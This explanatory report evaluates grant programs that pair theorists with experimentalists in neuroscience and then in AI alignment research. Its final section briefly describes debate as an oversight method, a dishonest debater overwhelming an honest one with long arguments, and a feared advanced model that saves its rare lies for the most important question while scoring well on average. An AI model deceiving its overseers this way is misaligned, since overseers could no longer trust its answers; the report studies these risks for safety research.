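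In Germany, the University of Freiburg founded its Bernstein center in 2010 to "bring together existing research projects" in computational neuroscience and neurotechnology, particularly those that already had outside money, according to Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Evolution*. An evaluator who counted joint papers from such a center would have to separate the partnerships it created from those that predated it.

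### Papers and citations

Bader and colleagues compared the papers from the BRAIN circuits programs with those from 127 ordinary NIH project grants in neuroscience. They measured how much each program published and how often other scientists cited its papers. They did not count how many papers had both a theorist and an experimentalist as authors, so their figures do not capture even the weakest sign of integration. The comparison also left out CRCNS.

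One of their measures, the relative citation ratio, compares a paper's citations with those of papers on related topics from the same year. A typical paper scores 1.0. All the figures in the table are medians, as Bader and colleagues published them:

| Award | Papers per award | Citations per award | Relative citation ratio per paper | Papers per $1 million | Citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
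| Full team award | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 2 | 195 |
| Exploratory team award | 9 | 132 | 1.5 | 3 | 38 |
| Full small-project award | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 2 | 14 |
| Exploratory small-project award | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Full award for recording inside the human brain | 6 | 73 | 1.9 | 1 | 21 |
| Exploratory award for recording inside the human brain | 11 | 212 | 2.5 | 5 | 62 |
| Grant for theories, models and methods | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 7 | 23 |
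| Ordinary project grant | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 5 | 117 |

Full teams published almost three times as many papers as holders of ordinary grants, and a typical team paper received far more citations, adjusted for topic and year. But the teams also had much more money, and they published two papers per million dollars, compared with five for ordinary grants.

According to the last column, the full teams made up for this with citations, earning 195 per million dollars compared with 117 for ordinary grants. That column is probably wrong for the BRAIN programs. Dividing citations per award by citations per million dollars should give roughly the cost of an award, which should be much higher for a five-year team than for a small project. Instead, the result is between $3.4 million and $3.5 million for all six BRAIN programs with enough citations to check. The staff seem to have used one average cost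 for every program.

The totals elsewhere in the review imply very different costs per award. NIH spent $280.7 million on 22 full team awards, or $12.8 million each, and $312.2 million on 137 full small-project awards, or $2.3 million each. At $12.8 million per award, the full teams earned about 52 citations per million dollars, less than half the figure for ordinary grants. The same correction would raise the figure for theories, models and methods grants from 23 to roughly 60 citations per million dollars.

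These corrected figures are rough, because dividing one median by another is not the same as calculating the ratio for each award. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the teams, because NIH made the first full team awards only in 2017 and many of their papers had had little time to collect citations by 2023. Even so, the teams' papers were expensive as well as unusually influential, and Bader and colleagues' data do not support their claim that the full teams were among the programs with the highest budget efficiency.

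Two scientists reviewed *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* for the journal *eLife*, which publishes its reviews. The first version compared the BRAIN papers only with other papers in the same fields. One reviewer objected that research good enough to win competitive funding will probably attract more citations than the average paper, whichever program pays for it. The journal judged the evidence for impact incomplete, and the NIH staff responded by adding the 127 ordinary grants to the comparison.

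The staff had written a separate manuscript about the teams, which the reviewers criticized more heavily. In the reviews published with the final article, one reviewer doubted that the relative citation ratio was a useful measure or that it showed the teams had succeeded. Bader and colleagues disagreed, because the ratio accounts for both year and topic. The other reviewer said that most of the results had already appeared in the companion manuscript, and that the passages on cultural change read more like a policy opinion piece than an analysis of the funding's impact. The staff merged the two manuscripts and shortened those passages. In its final assessment, the journal called the summary convincing.

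The added comparison only partly resolves the objection about selection. The holders of ordinary grants had also won a competition, but not the one for teams, in which NIH looked for several strong laboratories with an ambitious plan. Such laboratories would probably attract many citations even if they worked separately. The papers they published separately in the same years would make a better comparison, as would the later work of teams that narrowly missed an award.

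Evaluators of the Human Frontier program had the same difficulty. The consultancy Prognos and the research analytics company Digital Science reviewed the program for its funder, which announced the results (Human Frontier Science Program, 2026). Of 15,945 papers published from 2008 to 2023 that acknowledged the program's support, more than a third were among the most-cited 10% in their fields worldwide. That is over three times the share expected by chance, but the funder had chosen these scientists because they were exceptional. It also funds individual fellows, so an unknown number of the papers did not come from its teams.

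An earlier evaluation, Science-Metrix's *Review of the Human Frontier Science Program*, which covered 2009 to 2018, used a more careful comparison based on two sets of papers. The evaluators drew the first set at random from the areas of life science in which the funded scientists mostly published. To compare the program with other funders of similar research, they made a second set of papers that cited at least two of the funded papers. They concluded that the program was better than most of the other funders at supporting outstanding teams capable of producing truly interdisciplinary knowledge.

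This is the best evidence here that a program's papers combined disciplines more than similar work did, but it doesn't show that the program caused the difference, because the funder selected teams partly for being interdisciplinary. A paper can also draw on physics and biology even if no physicist changed a biologist's experiment.

### Results that crossed between partners

In the 2005 sessions on collaboration, one CRCNS investigator said it was exciting to do experiments based on theory. The investigator may have been testing a prediction, but NSF did not record which experiment it was or how it turned out. The grantees also said that frequent contact was essential, whether in person, by telephone or by email. Such contact makes it easier for one partner to influence the other, but it does not show that they integrated their work, since partners who work in parallel can also talk often.

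A separate session on the program's future was less encouraging. More than 30 participants discussed how to build a community, and most thought that successful research often required interaction between experiment and computation. But they said that projects alternating between lab experiments and computer simulations were less common in neuroscience than in other sciences. The organizers had asked for success stories from CRCNS and elsewhere, but the session summary describes no CRCNS projects. Participants also complained that modelers developed many models independently of each other, and often of experimental evidence.

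These remarks are fairly credible, because people who want a program to continue have little reason to play down what their field has achieved. But they were about neuroscience in general, and even the oldest CRCNS projects had been running for less than about three years. A pair might need most of that time to build a model, make a prediction and finish one experiment.

Langfeldt asked the Human Frontier grantees how important the collaboration was for the results in their own part of the project. Eighty-two percent rated its importance as clearly positive, and 16 percent as partly positive. Only two of the 184 reported a negative effect. Langfeldt concluded that the participants had integrated their research at least to some degree.

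The answers don't fully support that conclusion. A laboratory that supplies a protein or a set of recordings can be vital to its partner's results without changing any of its own plans. In the mouse project, a theorist with no other source of data would say that the experimentalist's recordings were of clearly positive importance, even if the experimentalist had never looked at a model. Langfeldt also surveyed only the lead applicants, who had usually put the team together and had the most reason to think well of it. The other members might have answered differently.

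The answers may also have depended on how far along the projects were. Well over 90 percent of lead investigators with grants from 2004 and 2005, whose projects were still fairly new, called the collaboration clearly positive. Only 65 percent of those with grants from 2003, who were in the final phase, did. Langfeldt suggested that new grantees were optimistic and that those nearing the end were realizing that their partners would not deliver everything they had hoped for. This is plausible, but only 26 people from the 2003 group answered, and about 80 percent of grantees from 2000 to 2002, who should have known how their projects had turned out, gave the highest rating.

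The most direct evidence of partnerships in name only comes from the comments. Some lead investigators wrote that it was hard to keep the other members interested in contributing after the team won the award. They suggested giving the leader more control over the money and making the team commit to meeting at least once a year. They also wanted applicants to describe each member's tasks, and the funder to screen out proposals with little sign of integration. Langfeldt does not say how many people made these comments. In the survey's multiple-choice question about problems, 14 percent reported "other collaboration problems", which may include some of these cases.

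Differences between disciplines seemed to cause little trouble. Only 3 percent of the lead investigators reported problems due to different scholarly backgrounds, while 35 percent reported problems with geographical distance and 49 percent reported no problems. This is surprising, given how often the CRCNS grantees complained about the gap between theory and experiment.

One explanation is that the complaints were mostly about reviewers and departments, and that scientists who choose each other get along well. Another is that most Human Frontier teams combined more closely related fields. Almost all their projects included fundamental life science, while only 15 percent included mathematics. Goodhill's group thought that a mathematician and a biologist were usually further apart intellectually than, for example, a chemist and an anatomist. The low figure may therefore understate the difficulties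 between theorists and experimentalists.

Bader and colleagues write that more quantitative, predictive modeling in the BRAIN programs led to more "cross-talk" between modelers and experimentalists. They include a map of the models that the full teams used, from small scales to large, but they do not describe an experiment that a model changed. They also cite a survey from the 2022 BRAIN investigators' meeting, where 31 percent of 520 respondents came from statistics, computational biology or computer science. This is good evidence that quantitative researchers had become a large part of the community. But many of them were probably data analysts, not theorists, and attendance at a meeting can't show who influenced whom.

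### Funding after the grant

In 2005 many CRCNS grantees worried that when their money ran out, ordinary panels would not rate explicitly collaborative applications highly. Some thought CRCNS itself might have to fund renewals, but the NSF report acknowledged that the program could not afford to keep supporting all the projects it had started. Participants suggested placing successful CRCNS investigators on ordinary NSF and NIH panels, perhaps when their grants came up for renewal. They also hoped that four NIH officials involved in the CRCNS reviews would now be better at finding suitable reviewers.

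Bader and colleagues later calculated how often various awards led to further NIH funding for similar work. Their continuation rate for CRCNS was the highest by far:

| Original award | Later award counted | Continuation rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRCNS | Similar NIH award | 95% |
| Exploratory team award | Any competing NIH award | 76% |
| Exploratory team award | Full team award | 59% |
| Ordinary pilot grant | Similar NIH award | 47% |
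| NIH grant for high-risk "transformative" research | Similar NIH award | 33% |
| Exploratory small-project award | Full small-project award | 13% |
| Ordinary project grant | Competing renewal | 13% |

The staff calculated the 95 percent in the first line by dividing the number of similar later awards by the number of original CRCNS awards. One original award could have several successors, so the rate is not the share of partnerships that continued. If 12 of 20 awards led to a total of 19 later ones and the other eight led to none, the rate would be 95 percent, although only 60 percent of the projects had continued. The staff do not report how many CRCNS awards they studied or how many had at least one successor.

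They also did not require the partners to stay together. For each principal investigator on an award, they searched for later NIH grants with similar content, then read the titles and abstracts to confirm that the work was a continuation. A grant that the experimentalist won alone would apparently count if it was on the same topic.

The continuation rate does not show whether pairs kept working together. Suppose that 100 pairs all split up when their grants ended, and that 95 of the 200 scientists each won one later grant alone. The continuation rate would be 95 percent, the same as if 95 pairs had each won a joint grant. Each scientist's chance of success would have been just under half, close to the 47 percent rate for ordinary pilot grants. There is no evidence that this happened, and it would be very surprising if no pairs had stayed together.

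The comparison with the 13 percent for ordinary project grants is also misleading. The staff describe that figure as the rate of competing renewals, in which a scientist asks NIH to extend the same grant. A new grant for the next stage of the research would apparently not count. But CRCNS investigators funded by NIH had to look for their next grant outside the program, so the staff had to count other awards. If they had also counted new grants that followed ordinary grants, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

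Selection probably raised the CRCNS rate too. A joint panel had picked these investigators from many applicants, and some would have won further grants whichever program had funded them first. The staff also looked at awards from a favorable period, 2014 to 2023, when the BRAIN circuits programs were funding quantitative work too. CRCNS pairs seeking their next grant then had far more places to apply than the grantees of 2005 did.

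The review's named authors all work for NIH. One of them, Grace Peng, represented an NIH institute at the 2005 CRCNS meeting, so the group had a tie to that program too. But they were mainly evaluating the BRAIN programs, and most of the BRAIN rates look low next to the CRCNS figure. They had little reason to exaggerate that figure, so the way they counted is a bigger problem than possible bias.

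Despite these problems, the figure is some evidence against the worst fears of 2005. NIH funded a lot of further work on topics that CRCNS had started, and panels other than the CRCNS one probably had to approve much of it. It is unknown whether the theorists stayed involved in that work, because a later grant without any modeling could still count as a continuation.

The 59 percent for exploratory BRAIN teams is easier to interpret, because Bader and colleagues followed each of the first 17 teams. An NIH team award is better evidence of lasting collaboration than a later grant to one investigator, although the team's members could have changed. The teams' rate was somewhat lower than the renewal rates for two established kinds of NIH award for large groups, which were 71 and 73 percent.

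The exploratory award was helpful but not essential, since 11 of the 20 full teams came from other sources. In five cases, two or more earlier awards had merged into one team. The scientists who merged their projects presumably expected to gain something from each other, but they may also have wanted the larger budget.

The Human Frontier Science Program also says its 2026 evaluation found that the increase in international collaboration often continued long after a grant had ended, and that many teams became long-term partnerships. The announcement gives no rate. *Evaluation of the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Prognos, describes a mixture of citation analysis, surveys, interviews and case studies, which should detect lasting partnerships better than grant records alone. Neither CRCNS nor the Bernstein Network seems to have published an outside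 evaluation on this scale.

The most basic question about CRCNS is whether the theorists and experimentalists it funded kept working together, and an analyst could answer it fairly easily. NIH lists its grants and their principal investigators in a public database. The analyst could take every CRCNS award that named both a theorist and an experimentalist, and count how many of those pairs were named together on at least one later award. The analyst would also need NSF's records, since a theorist may be more likely to get the next grant there. This count would miss pairs who kept publishing together without a shared grant, but a search for joint papers would find most of them.

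## What studies of other grant programs show about creating collaborations

None of the neuroscience programs had a proper control group, so nobody knows how many of their partnerships would have formed, lasted or succeeded without the money. Researchers have come closer to measuring this in other grant programs. Some randomly assigned scientists at Harvard to meet before a grant competition, and others compared teams in Switzerland that won grants with teams that lost.

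If the pair in the hypothetical mouse project won a grant and published together, the grant might have caused the collaboration, or the panel might have picked two scientists who already worked well together. To tell which, a funder needs to compare its winners with similar scientists it did not help. The surest way to make the two groups similar is to choose whom to help by lottery.

The answer also depends on what the funder wants to achieve. There is fairly good evidence that funders can prompt scientists to form partnerships, and that ordinary review panels are less likely to approve proposals that span distant fields. There is much less evidence on whether the partnerships last or produce better research.

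### Random meetings at Harvard

In November 2011, Harvard invited its life scientists to compete for $50,000 pilot grants, totaling up to $800,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Progress in this field requires knowledge of both the scanners and the diseases, which one person rarely has. Each application had to name a principal investigator and at least one co-investigator. The competition therefore resembled CRCNS more than most grant programs do.

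In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues describe how they turned the grant program into an experiment. At least one scientist on each application had to attend one of three evening meetings in early 2012. About 400 scientists came, and each evening the organizers divided them at random among four rooms. The scientists in each room spent 90 minutes discussing each other's ideas in front of posters, with half the room presenting at a time. Everyone heard the same introduction, could mingle during a break, and later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. So the only planned difference between two scientists in the same room and two in different rooms was that the first two spent the 90 minutes together.

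The meetings appeared to increase collaboration. Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28 percent later applied together, a rate about 75 percent higher than the 0.16 percent for pairs in different rooms. The percentages are small because they cover all of the roughly 26,600 possible pairs. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues estimate that about 11 would have done so anyway. The organizers thus got about eight extra pairs for roughly 600 hours of scientists' time, or 75 hours per pair, which seems reasonable if the partnerships were any good.

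The result is uncertain because there were so few pairs. The simplest estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent for the increase, but their standard error implies a wider interval that includes zero.

The effect also seems to have come mostly from scientists who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Boudreau and colleagues write that sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35 to 0.94 percent for these pairs, and the counts in their tables imply a larger rise, to more than 1 percent. They detected no effect for pairs from different clinical areas.

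Pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician are the most relevant to neuroscience because their skills differed. Sharing a room helped these pairs about as much as it helped others, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference in either direction. Meeting in person may therefore help people with different skills collaborate if they already care about the same problem.

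Scientists who had published together before were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person from the meetings, who satisfied the two-person rule with a partner who hadn't attended, presumably in many cases a colleague they already knew.

The timing may have helped too. Harvard held its meetings about five weeks before the deadline, so scientists who met a promising partner still had time to apply together, unlike those at the 2025 CRCNS meeting.

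### Winners, losers and non-applicants in Switzerland

The Swiss National Science Foundation started the Sinergia program in 2008 to support joint research by scientists at different institutions. Teams usually have four or five members and ask for an average of 1.67 million Swiss francs. They can come from different disciplines or from different specialties within one discipline. Reviewers consider what the joint approach adds and whether the groups complement each other.

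Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, asked whether teams needed the money to benefit or whether applying together was enough. In a 2018 conference version of the paper, Ayoubi and colleagues analyzed 255 applications from 2008 to 2012 in engineering, science and medicine, with 775 applicants. About 45 percent of the applications won. For each applicant, they also found a scientist at a Swiss university with a similar record who had not applied. They then compared the five years before the application with the five years after it:

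| Group | Published with a co-applicant, before | After | Average papers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 37% | 71% | 30.2 | 36.3 |
| Losers | 42% | 61% | 34.3 | 38.6 |
| Similar scientists who did not apply | 2% | 1% | 30.6 | 30.4 |

The share of applicants who published with at least one co-applicant rose by 34 percentage points among winners and by 19 points among losers, so more than half as large an increase occurred without the grant. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that winning raised the chance of a joint paper by 17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 26.

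This is good evidence that the money made a difference. Losing teams are an imperfect control group because reviewers thought their proposals were worse, and a team with a poor plan may be less likely to carry it out. But Ayoubi and colleagues accounted for the reviewers' grades. They also compared only applications graded 3 or 4 out of 6, close to the cutoff for funding, and got consistent results.

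It is much less certain that applying together created partnerships among the teams that lost. Four scientists who have already decided to work together will probably both apply for a grant and publish a paper. Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that applying raised the chance of a joint paper by 19 percentage points, relative to scientists who did not apply. But the scientists who did not apply had no plans to work with these teams, so they are a poor comparison for this purpose. A better comparison would be teams that wanted to apply together but couldn't, for example because a member fell ill just before the deadline.

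Joint papers are also a generous measure of collaboration, because one paper on any subject with one of several partners was enough, and many applicants had published with a partner before. Still, the rise in the table means that at least a third of the winners and at least 19 percent of the losers published with a co-applicant after five or more years without doing so.

At both Harvard and Sinergia, everyone who applied needed a partner. The comparisons can therefore show what a meeting or a grant adds to such a rule, but not what the rule does by itself. To find that out, a funder could randomly assign interested scientists to two groups, require partners in one and make them optional in the other, and follow both. The group with the rule would certainly submit more joint proposals, so the more interesting result would be how many of the partners were still influencing each other's work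 three years later.

### Whether the partnerships last

Boudreau and colleagues tracked pairs only until they applied for the grant, so they don't know which of the about eight extra pairs ever did an experiment together. Ayoubi and colleagues followed scientists for five years from the application, but for the winners that period includes the grant. A joint paper in the fourth year may therefore report work that the grant paid for, and it doesn't show that the partners kept working together after the money ran out.

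A 2008 paper by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler provides some indirect evidence. They examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators on interdisciplinary projects and found that pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties. Distance and differences in discipline also weakened these pairs' ties less than those of new pairs. The paper's abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from an evolutionary biology center.

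Experienced pairs may have done better because they had learned how to work together. If so, funding a first project is partly an investment in the second, since a theorist who has spent three years learning why some recordings are useless will waste less of the experimentalist's time on the next grant. But the explanation could also be selection. Scientists who dislike working together rarely start a second project, so the bad matches may have already split up. In that case, a first grant would be useful mainly for finding out who gets along.

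Either explanation is a problem for a program that prefers new partnerships. CRCNS reviewers consider whether a project brings together new combinations of investigators, but Cummings and Kiesler's results suggest that new pairs from different fields and cities are the most likely to struggle, so a funder that supports them should expect more of them to fail.

### Whether joint projects produce better research

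Winning a Sinergia grant had no clear effect on how much scientists published or how often others cited their papers. Winners' output rose about 3 percent more than that of unsuccessful applicants, with a confidence interval of −5 to 12 percent. The estimated gain in citations per paper was about 9 percent, but that interval also included zero. The grants may have brought modest improvements, but a large increase in the number of papers is unlikely.

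Applying seemed to matter more. Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that applicants published 43 percent more papers than similar scientists who did not apply, in journals with a slightly higher average impact, but that their papers received about a third fewer citations per year. The researchers attribute this to applicants entering fields where nobody knew them yet, and found that applicants began citing journals further from their previous subjects.

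The 43 percent estimate probably overstates the effect of writing a proposal. Applicants' raw average rose only 16 percent, from 32.5 papers in five years to 37.6, while the other group's stayed at about 30. The larger estimate comes from comparing logarithms, which give more weight to scientists who nearly stopped publishing. Also, a scientist with a good new idea is more likely both to apply for a grant and to publish a lot afterward, and matching people by their past records can't remove that difference. Ayoubi and colleagues accept that selection may have exaggerated their results but doubt that it reversed the direction of the effect.

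Boudreau and colleagues also compared the applications' quality. Grant reviewers, who did not know who had written the applications, gave similar scores to pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not. With only 18 applications from same-room pairs, the study could have detected only a large difference, but it is mildly reassuring that the meetings did not produce obviously worse proposals.

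Cummings and Kiesler provide the most informative results on why joint projects go wrong. They first studied 62 collaborations funded by NSF in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract that NESCent reprinted, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with leaders from fewer disciplines, but projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing the researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

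*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 NSF projects. Teams that coordinated more, especially by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators, were more likely to produce new knowledge, build tools and train students. Teams spread over more universities coordinated less, which statistically accounted for their poorer outcomes.

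These results give some support to the CRCNS coordination plan. They also suggest that the mouse pair should worry about being at different universities at least as much as about being from different fields. Working across universities can be difficult for mundane reasons. The US National Academies' report *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) mentions conflicting teaching schedules and different interpretations of the rules on human subjects and intellectual property. In a 2011 essay, Cummings and Kiesler describe a project in which one university needed equipment that its partner owned, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the partner from moving it.

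But none of this proves that more coordination causes better research. Investigators on a project that is going well have more to talk about, so success may lead to coordination as well as result from it. The projects also reported their own outcomes. A funder could require monthly calls without improving the research.

Requiring collaboration also has drawbacks, which comparisons of successful projects mostly leave out. Cummings and Kiesler point out in their essay that when a funder requires several investigators, the lead scientist has to find people willing to take part, which may take time away from their own research. Everyone then spends more time writing proposals and getting to know each other. Most of this time is lost if the application fails, unless Ayoubi and colleagues are right that applying is useful in itself. The Swiss funder and applicants told them that Sinergia required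 little paperwork, so most of the effort went into planning the science. Applicants who spend weeks on budgets and forms are less likely to benefit in the same way.

NIH (2026) now advises scientists to think carefully before naming more than one principal investigator on a grant. It suggests they ask whether they will share the major decisions and whether another arrangement would work as well. It also advises choosing leaders for their role in the science, not for credit or prestige. If a program requires two investigators, a scientist who decides that one leader is enough must still find a second or apply elsewhere.

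### Whether ordinary panels mark joint proposals down

CRCNS grantees complained that ordinary panels disliked work that combined theory and experiment. An Australian study, *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), partly supports them. It analyzed all 18,476 proposals submitted from 2010 to 2014 to a national program that funds basic research in every discipline. Its data included rejected proposals, which is rare.

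Applicants had to choose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score each proposal from 0 to 1 with a formula that ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A project in a single field scores 0. The score rises when a project is divided more evenly among its fields and when those fields are less closely related, so biology with art scores higher than biochemistry with genetics.

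Broader proposals were less likely to succeed. According to the equation that Bromham and colleagues fitted to the data, the chance of success falls from about 20 percent for a score of 0 to about 15 percent for a score of 1, which makes the broadest proposals about a quarter less likely to succeed than the narrowest. The pattern held in nearly every field, and it remained after the researchers accounted for the type of university.

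Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, whatever their breadth. The panels apparently objected to projects that covered distant fields, not to teams. The number of investigators was also only weakly related to breadth, so a funder that requires a second investigator may not get a second discipline.

Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that broad proposals may have been worse on average, because it is harder to write a focused plan that covers two fields, so their study can't show that the panels were unfair. One way to find out would be to compare how the funded projects turned out. If panels held broad proposals to a higher standard, the few they funded should have done better than the narrow ones. Among the 62 projects that Cummings and Kiesler studied, those with more disciplines did about as well as the rest, which suggests no such advantage, but these projects came from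 a different country and a program meant for collaboration.

The Australian Research Council, which runs the program, took the criticism seriously. In *Interdisciplinary projects*, a written answer to a senator, it said it had begun to let applicants identify their proposals as interdisciplinary and to recruit assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. In 2017, 18.5 percent of the proposals identified this way were funded, compared with 18.7 percent of all proposals.

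This does not show that the changes solved the problem. The figure for all proposals includes the interdisciplinary ones, which made up 59 percent of the funded projects. These numbers imply a rate of about 19 percent for the remaining proposals, so the gap was still only half a percentage point. But if most funded projects are labeled interdisciplinary, many of them must combine closely related fields. The council also counted all its funding schemes, whereas Bromham and colleagues studied one. Calculating the original score for the newer applications would be necessary to determine whether broad proposals had caught up.

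Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be unable to judge how a project plans to combine several. It also suggests that different kinds of interdisciplinary work may need different kinds of review. This is a plausible explanation of the Australian results and a good argument for the mixed panels that CRCNS uses. A direct test would send the same proposals to a mixed panel and an ordinary one, but each proposal in the Australian data went through only one process.

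### Why the results may not apply to theorists and experimentalists

The Harvard scientists were unusually well placed to work together, because they belonged to the same medical system and most worked in a few hospitals within a short shuttle ride of each other. A theorist in a physics department may be hundreds of miles from the right experimentalist and know little of the experimentalist's vocabulary. Such people have more to gain from a meeting because they are less likely to meet by chance, but they may also need much longer than 90 minutes.

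The exchange between partners is also different. An imaging specialist can give a clinician a better scan, the clinician can supply a medical use for the technology, and neither has to change how they work. In the mouse project, the theorist's model may require the experimentalist to spend a year on a recording that nobody else thinks is worthwhile. An experimentalist might happily add a theorist to an application but refuse to make that recording. We can therefore learn little about integration from evidence about joint applications.

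The Sinergia results probably overstate how well a theorist and an experimentalist would do without a grant. Ayoubi and colleagues suggest that applicants could pay for research from other sources, and many applicants were established professors with productive laboratories. If the mouse pair didn't win a grant, the theorist could still fit models to the experimentalist's existing recordings, which costs little. But the silencing experiment, the part of the project that tests the theory, would have to wait for money. The pair might therefore publish a joint paper without ever finding out which model was right.

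The effect of distance is harder to judge, because the projects Cummings and Kiesler studied date from a time when sharing large datasets and talking by video were much more difficult. A theorist who needs only data files may now work almost as well from another city. But in 2008 Cummings and Kiesler saw no evidence that the technology of the time had removed the barriers to working at a distance, and a theorist who never watches an experiment can still misunderstand the data.

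The Australian penalty may not apply in full either. Bromham and colleagues measured the distance between researchers' fields, not between their methods. A theorist who has long modeled neurons might classify the mouse project entirely as neuroscience, and it would score 0 even though half of it was mathematics. The same project would score much higher if the theorist chose a field of physics. Reviewers would see the same equations in both cases, and a panel of physiologists might object to them equally.

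## How theory and experiment are divided and funded in AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Like neuroscience, it has theorists and experimentalists, and its funders have to decide whether to make them apply together. The neuroscience programs are a useful precedent, but alignment experiments are often quicker than animal recordings, and one person can often do both theory and experiments. Companies own the strongest AI systems, which limits what outside scientists can test. The British government's alignment program and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences have encouraged collaboration without requiring it. NSF did require an expert from each side in a related area of computing.

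### Proofs, experiments and the example of debate

In AI, the word "model" usually means the trained system that an experimentalist studies, and not a theorist's equations.

Alignment theorists write proofs and mathematical descriptions of how AI systems learn, how they would behave as agents pursuing goals, or how people could oversee systems that know more than they do. Experimentalists train AI models and test their behavior. In May 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued that these kinds of work depend on each other, because a method needs a theoretical argument that it will work, data that support the theory, and engineering that makes it cheap enough to use.

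Debate, a method researchers proposed in 2018, shows how theory and experiment can interact. It is meant to address the problem that people will find it hard to reward an AI model for good answers once they can no longer check the answers themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hope that honesty is the best way to win.

Experiments revealed a flaw in this idea, according to UK AISI. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so long that an honest opponent would need exponentially more time to refute it. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the one bad step among thousands. People played the debaters in those early experiments, so the experiments tested the rules of the game and not the behavior of AI models. The result still led theorists to design a new version, prover-estimator debate,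 to deal with such arguments. They published it in 2025.

In the new version, one AI system (the prover) breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another (the estimator) judges how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses which to examine further. The theorists proved that if both play the game well enough, the prover's claims will be correct most of the time. Among other things, they assumed that an answer rests on multiple independent pieces of evidence, so that a small mistake about one doesn't overturn the conclusion.

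That assumption could easily fail. An AI model might offer five reasons to think a bridge design is safe that all depend on the same load calculation. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, one of its lists of problems it wanted to fund, UK AISI asked how researchers could test whether the assumption holds for a given topic. In May 2025 it also listed a basic trial of the new game, with people or current AI systems, as work still to be done, although the proof already existed.

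Some of the theory cannot be tested directly. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, so nobody could run it on a large problem. An experimentalist would have to train an ordinary AI model as the estimator and test whether it is good enough.

A theorist and an experimentalist could work well together here. If the experimentalist found that an AI model's reasons usually shared a source, the theorist would have to weaken the assumption or limit the theorem to topics where it holds. Working alone, the theorist might never learn that the assumption was false, and an experimentalist who didn't know the proof would have little reason to check it.

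### Testing claims about future systems

The mouse in the invented timing project exists, so a good enough experiment could settle how it judges ten seconds. Alignment researchers are often most concerned about AI systems that nobody has built yet. UK AISI described three ways to get evidence about them from current ones:

- A non-expert works with an AI model, and researchers check whether the two together can match an expert.
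- A theorist explains why a method should keep working on tasks too hard for people to check, and an experimentalist tests an assumption behind that explanation.
- One team trains bad goals into an AI model. Another applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and then measures how much of the bad behavior remains.

UK AISI pointed out that the tasks people can check may also be the ones where alignment methods work unusually well, so comparison with an expert could miss the failures that matter. Testing an assumption avoids this problem, but it requires someone who understands the theory and someone who can design the experiment.

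A theorist can also help an experimentalist decide what to measure. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an AI model answers honestly 99.9 percent of the time. In ordinary learning theory, the remaining errors are scattered at random. But the institute's team worried that an advanced model could choose when to fail. If it saved its one lie in a thousand for the most important question, it would be dangerous but still score extremely well in an experiment that measured average honesty.

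The institute thinks that experiments on current AI models may be too weak to establish safety on their own and that a full formal proof may be too hard, so it wants to combine the two. This is the best argument for pairing theorists with experimentalists in alignment, and it is stronger than the equivalent argument in neuroscience.

### Cheap tests and expensive computing

A neuroscience laboratory can spend months training mice before it records anything useful, whereas an alignment researcher can copy an AI model and repeat a test thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. A theorist and an experimentalist with a four-year alignment grant could therefore move between theory and experiment many times, which makes pairing them more productive than in neuroscience.

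Alignment has less need for a rule requiring theorists and experimentalists to work together, because its experiments can be much shorter. In neuroscience, a theorist may have to persuade an experimentalist to spend a year on a risky recording in mice. A comparable alignment experiment might take a week, and a colleague may run it without a joint grant.

But experiments with the most capable systems can be expensive. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, more than twice the most that a CRCNS project usually receives in a year. Few university scientists would use nearly that much, and OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own product. Still, alignment experiments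 may not always fit in a small grant.

### Access to the strongest systems

A neuroscientist with a microscope can record from any mouse the laboratory owns, but researchers who want to study the strongest AI models depend on the companies that built them. Outsiders can usually pay to query these models, but they generally can't inspect their inner workings or change how the companies train them. This is a serious limitation for research on debate, because its central claims are about what happens during training. Researchers can train publicly released models instead, but then they have to argue that the results apply to stronger ones.

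Even invited outsiders face limits. The Rundown AI reported that when the evaluation group METR studied how fast Anthropic's AI models were improving, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

Company employees have better access than university researchers, so for some questions an average experimentalist at an AI company may be a more useful partner than an excellent one at a university. At OpenAI, the measured amount of work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January through September 2026, partly because the company hired people and moved staff into the area.

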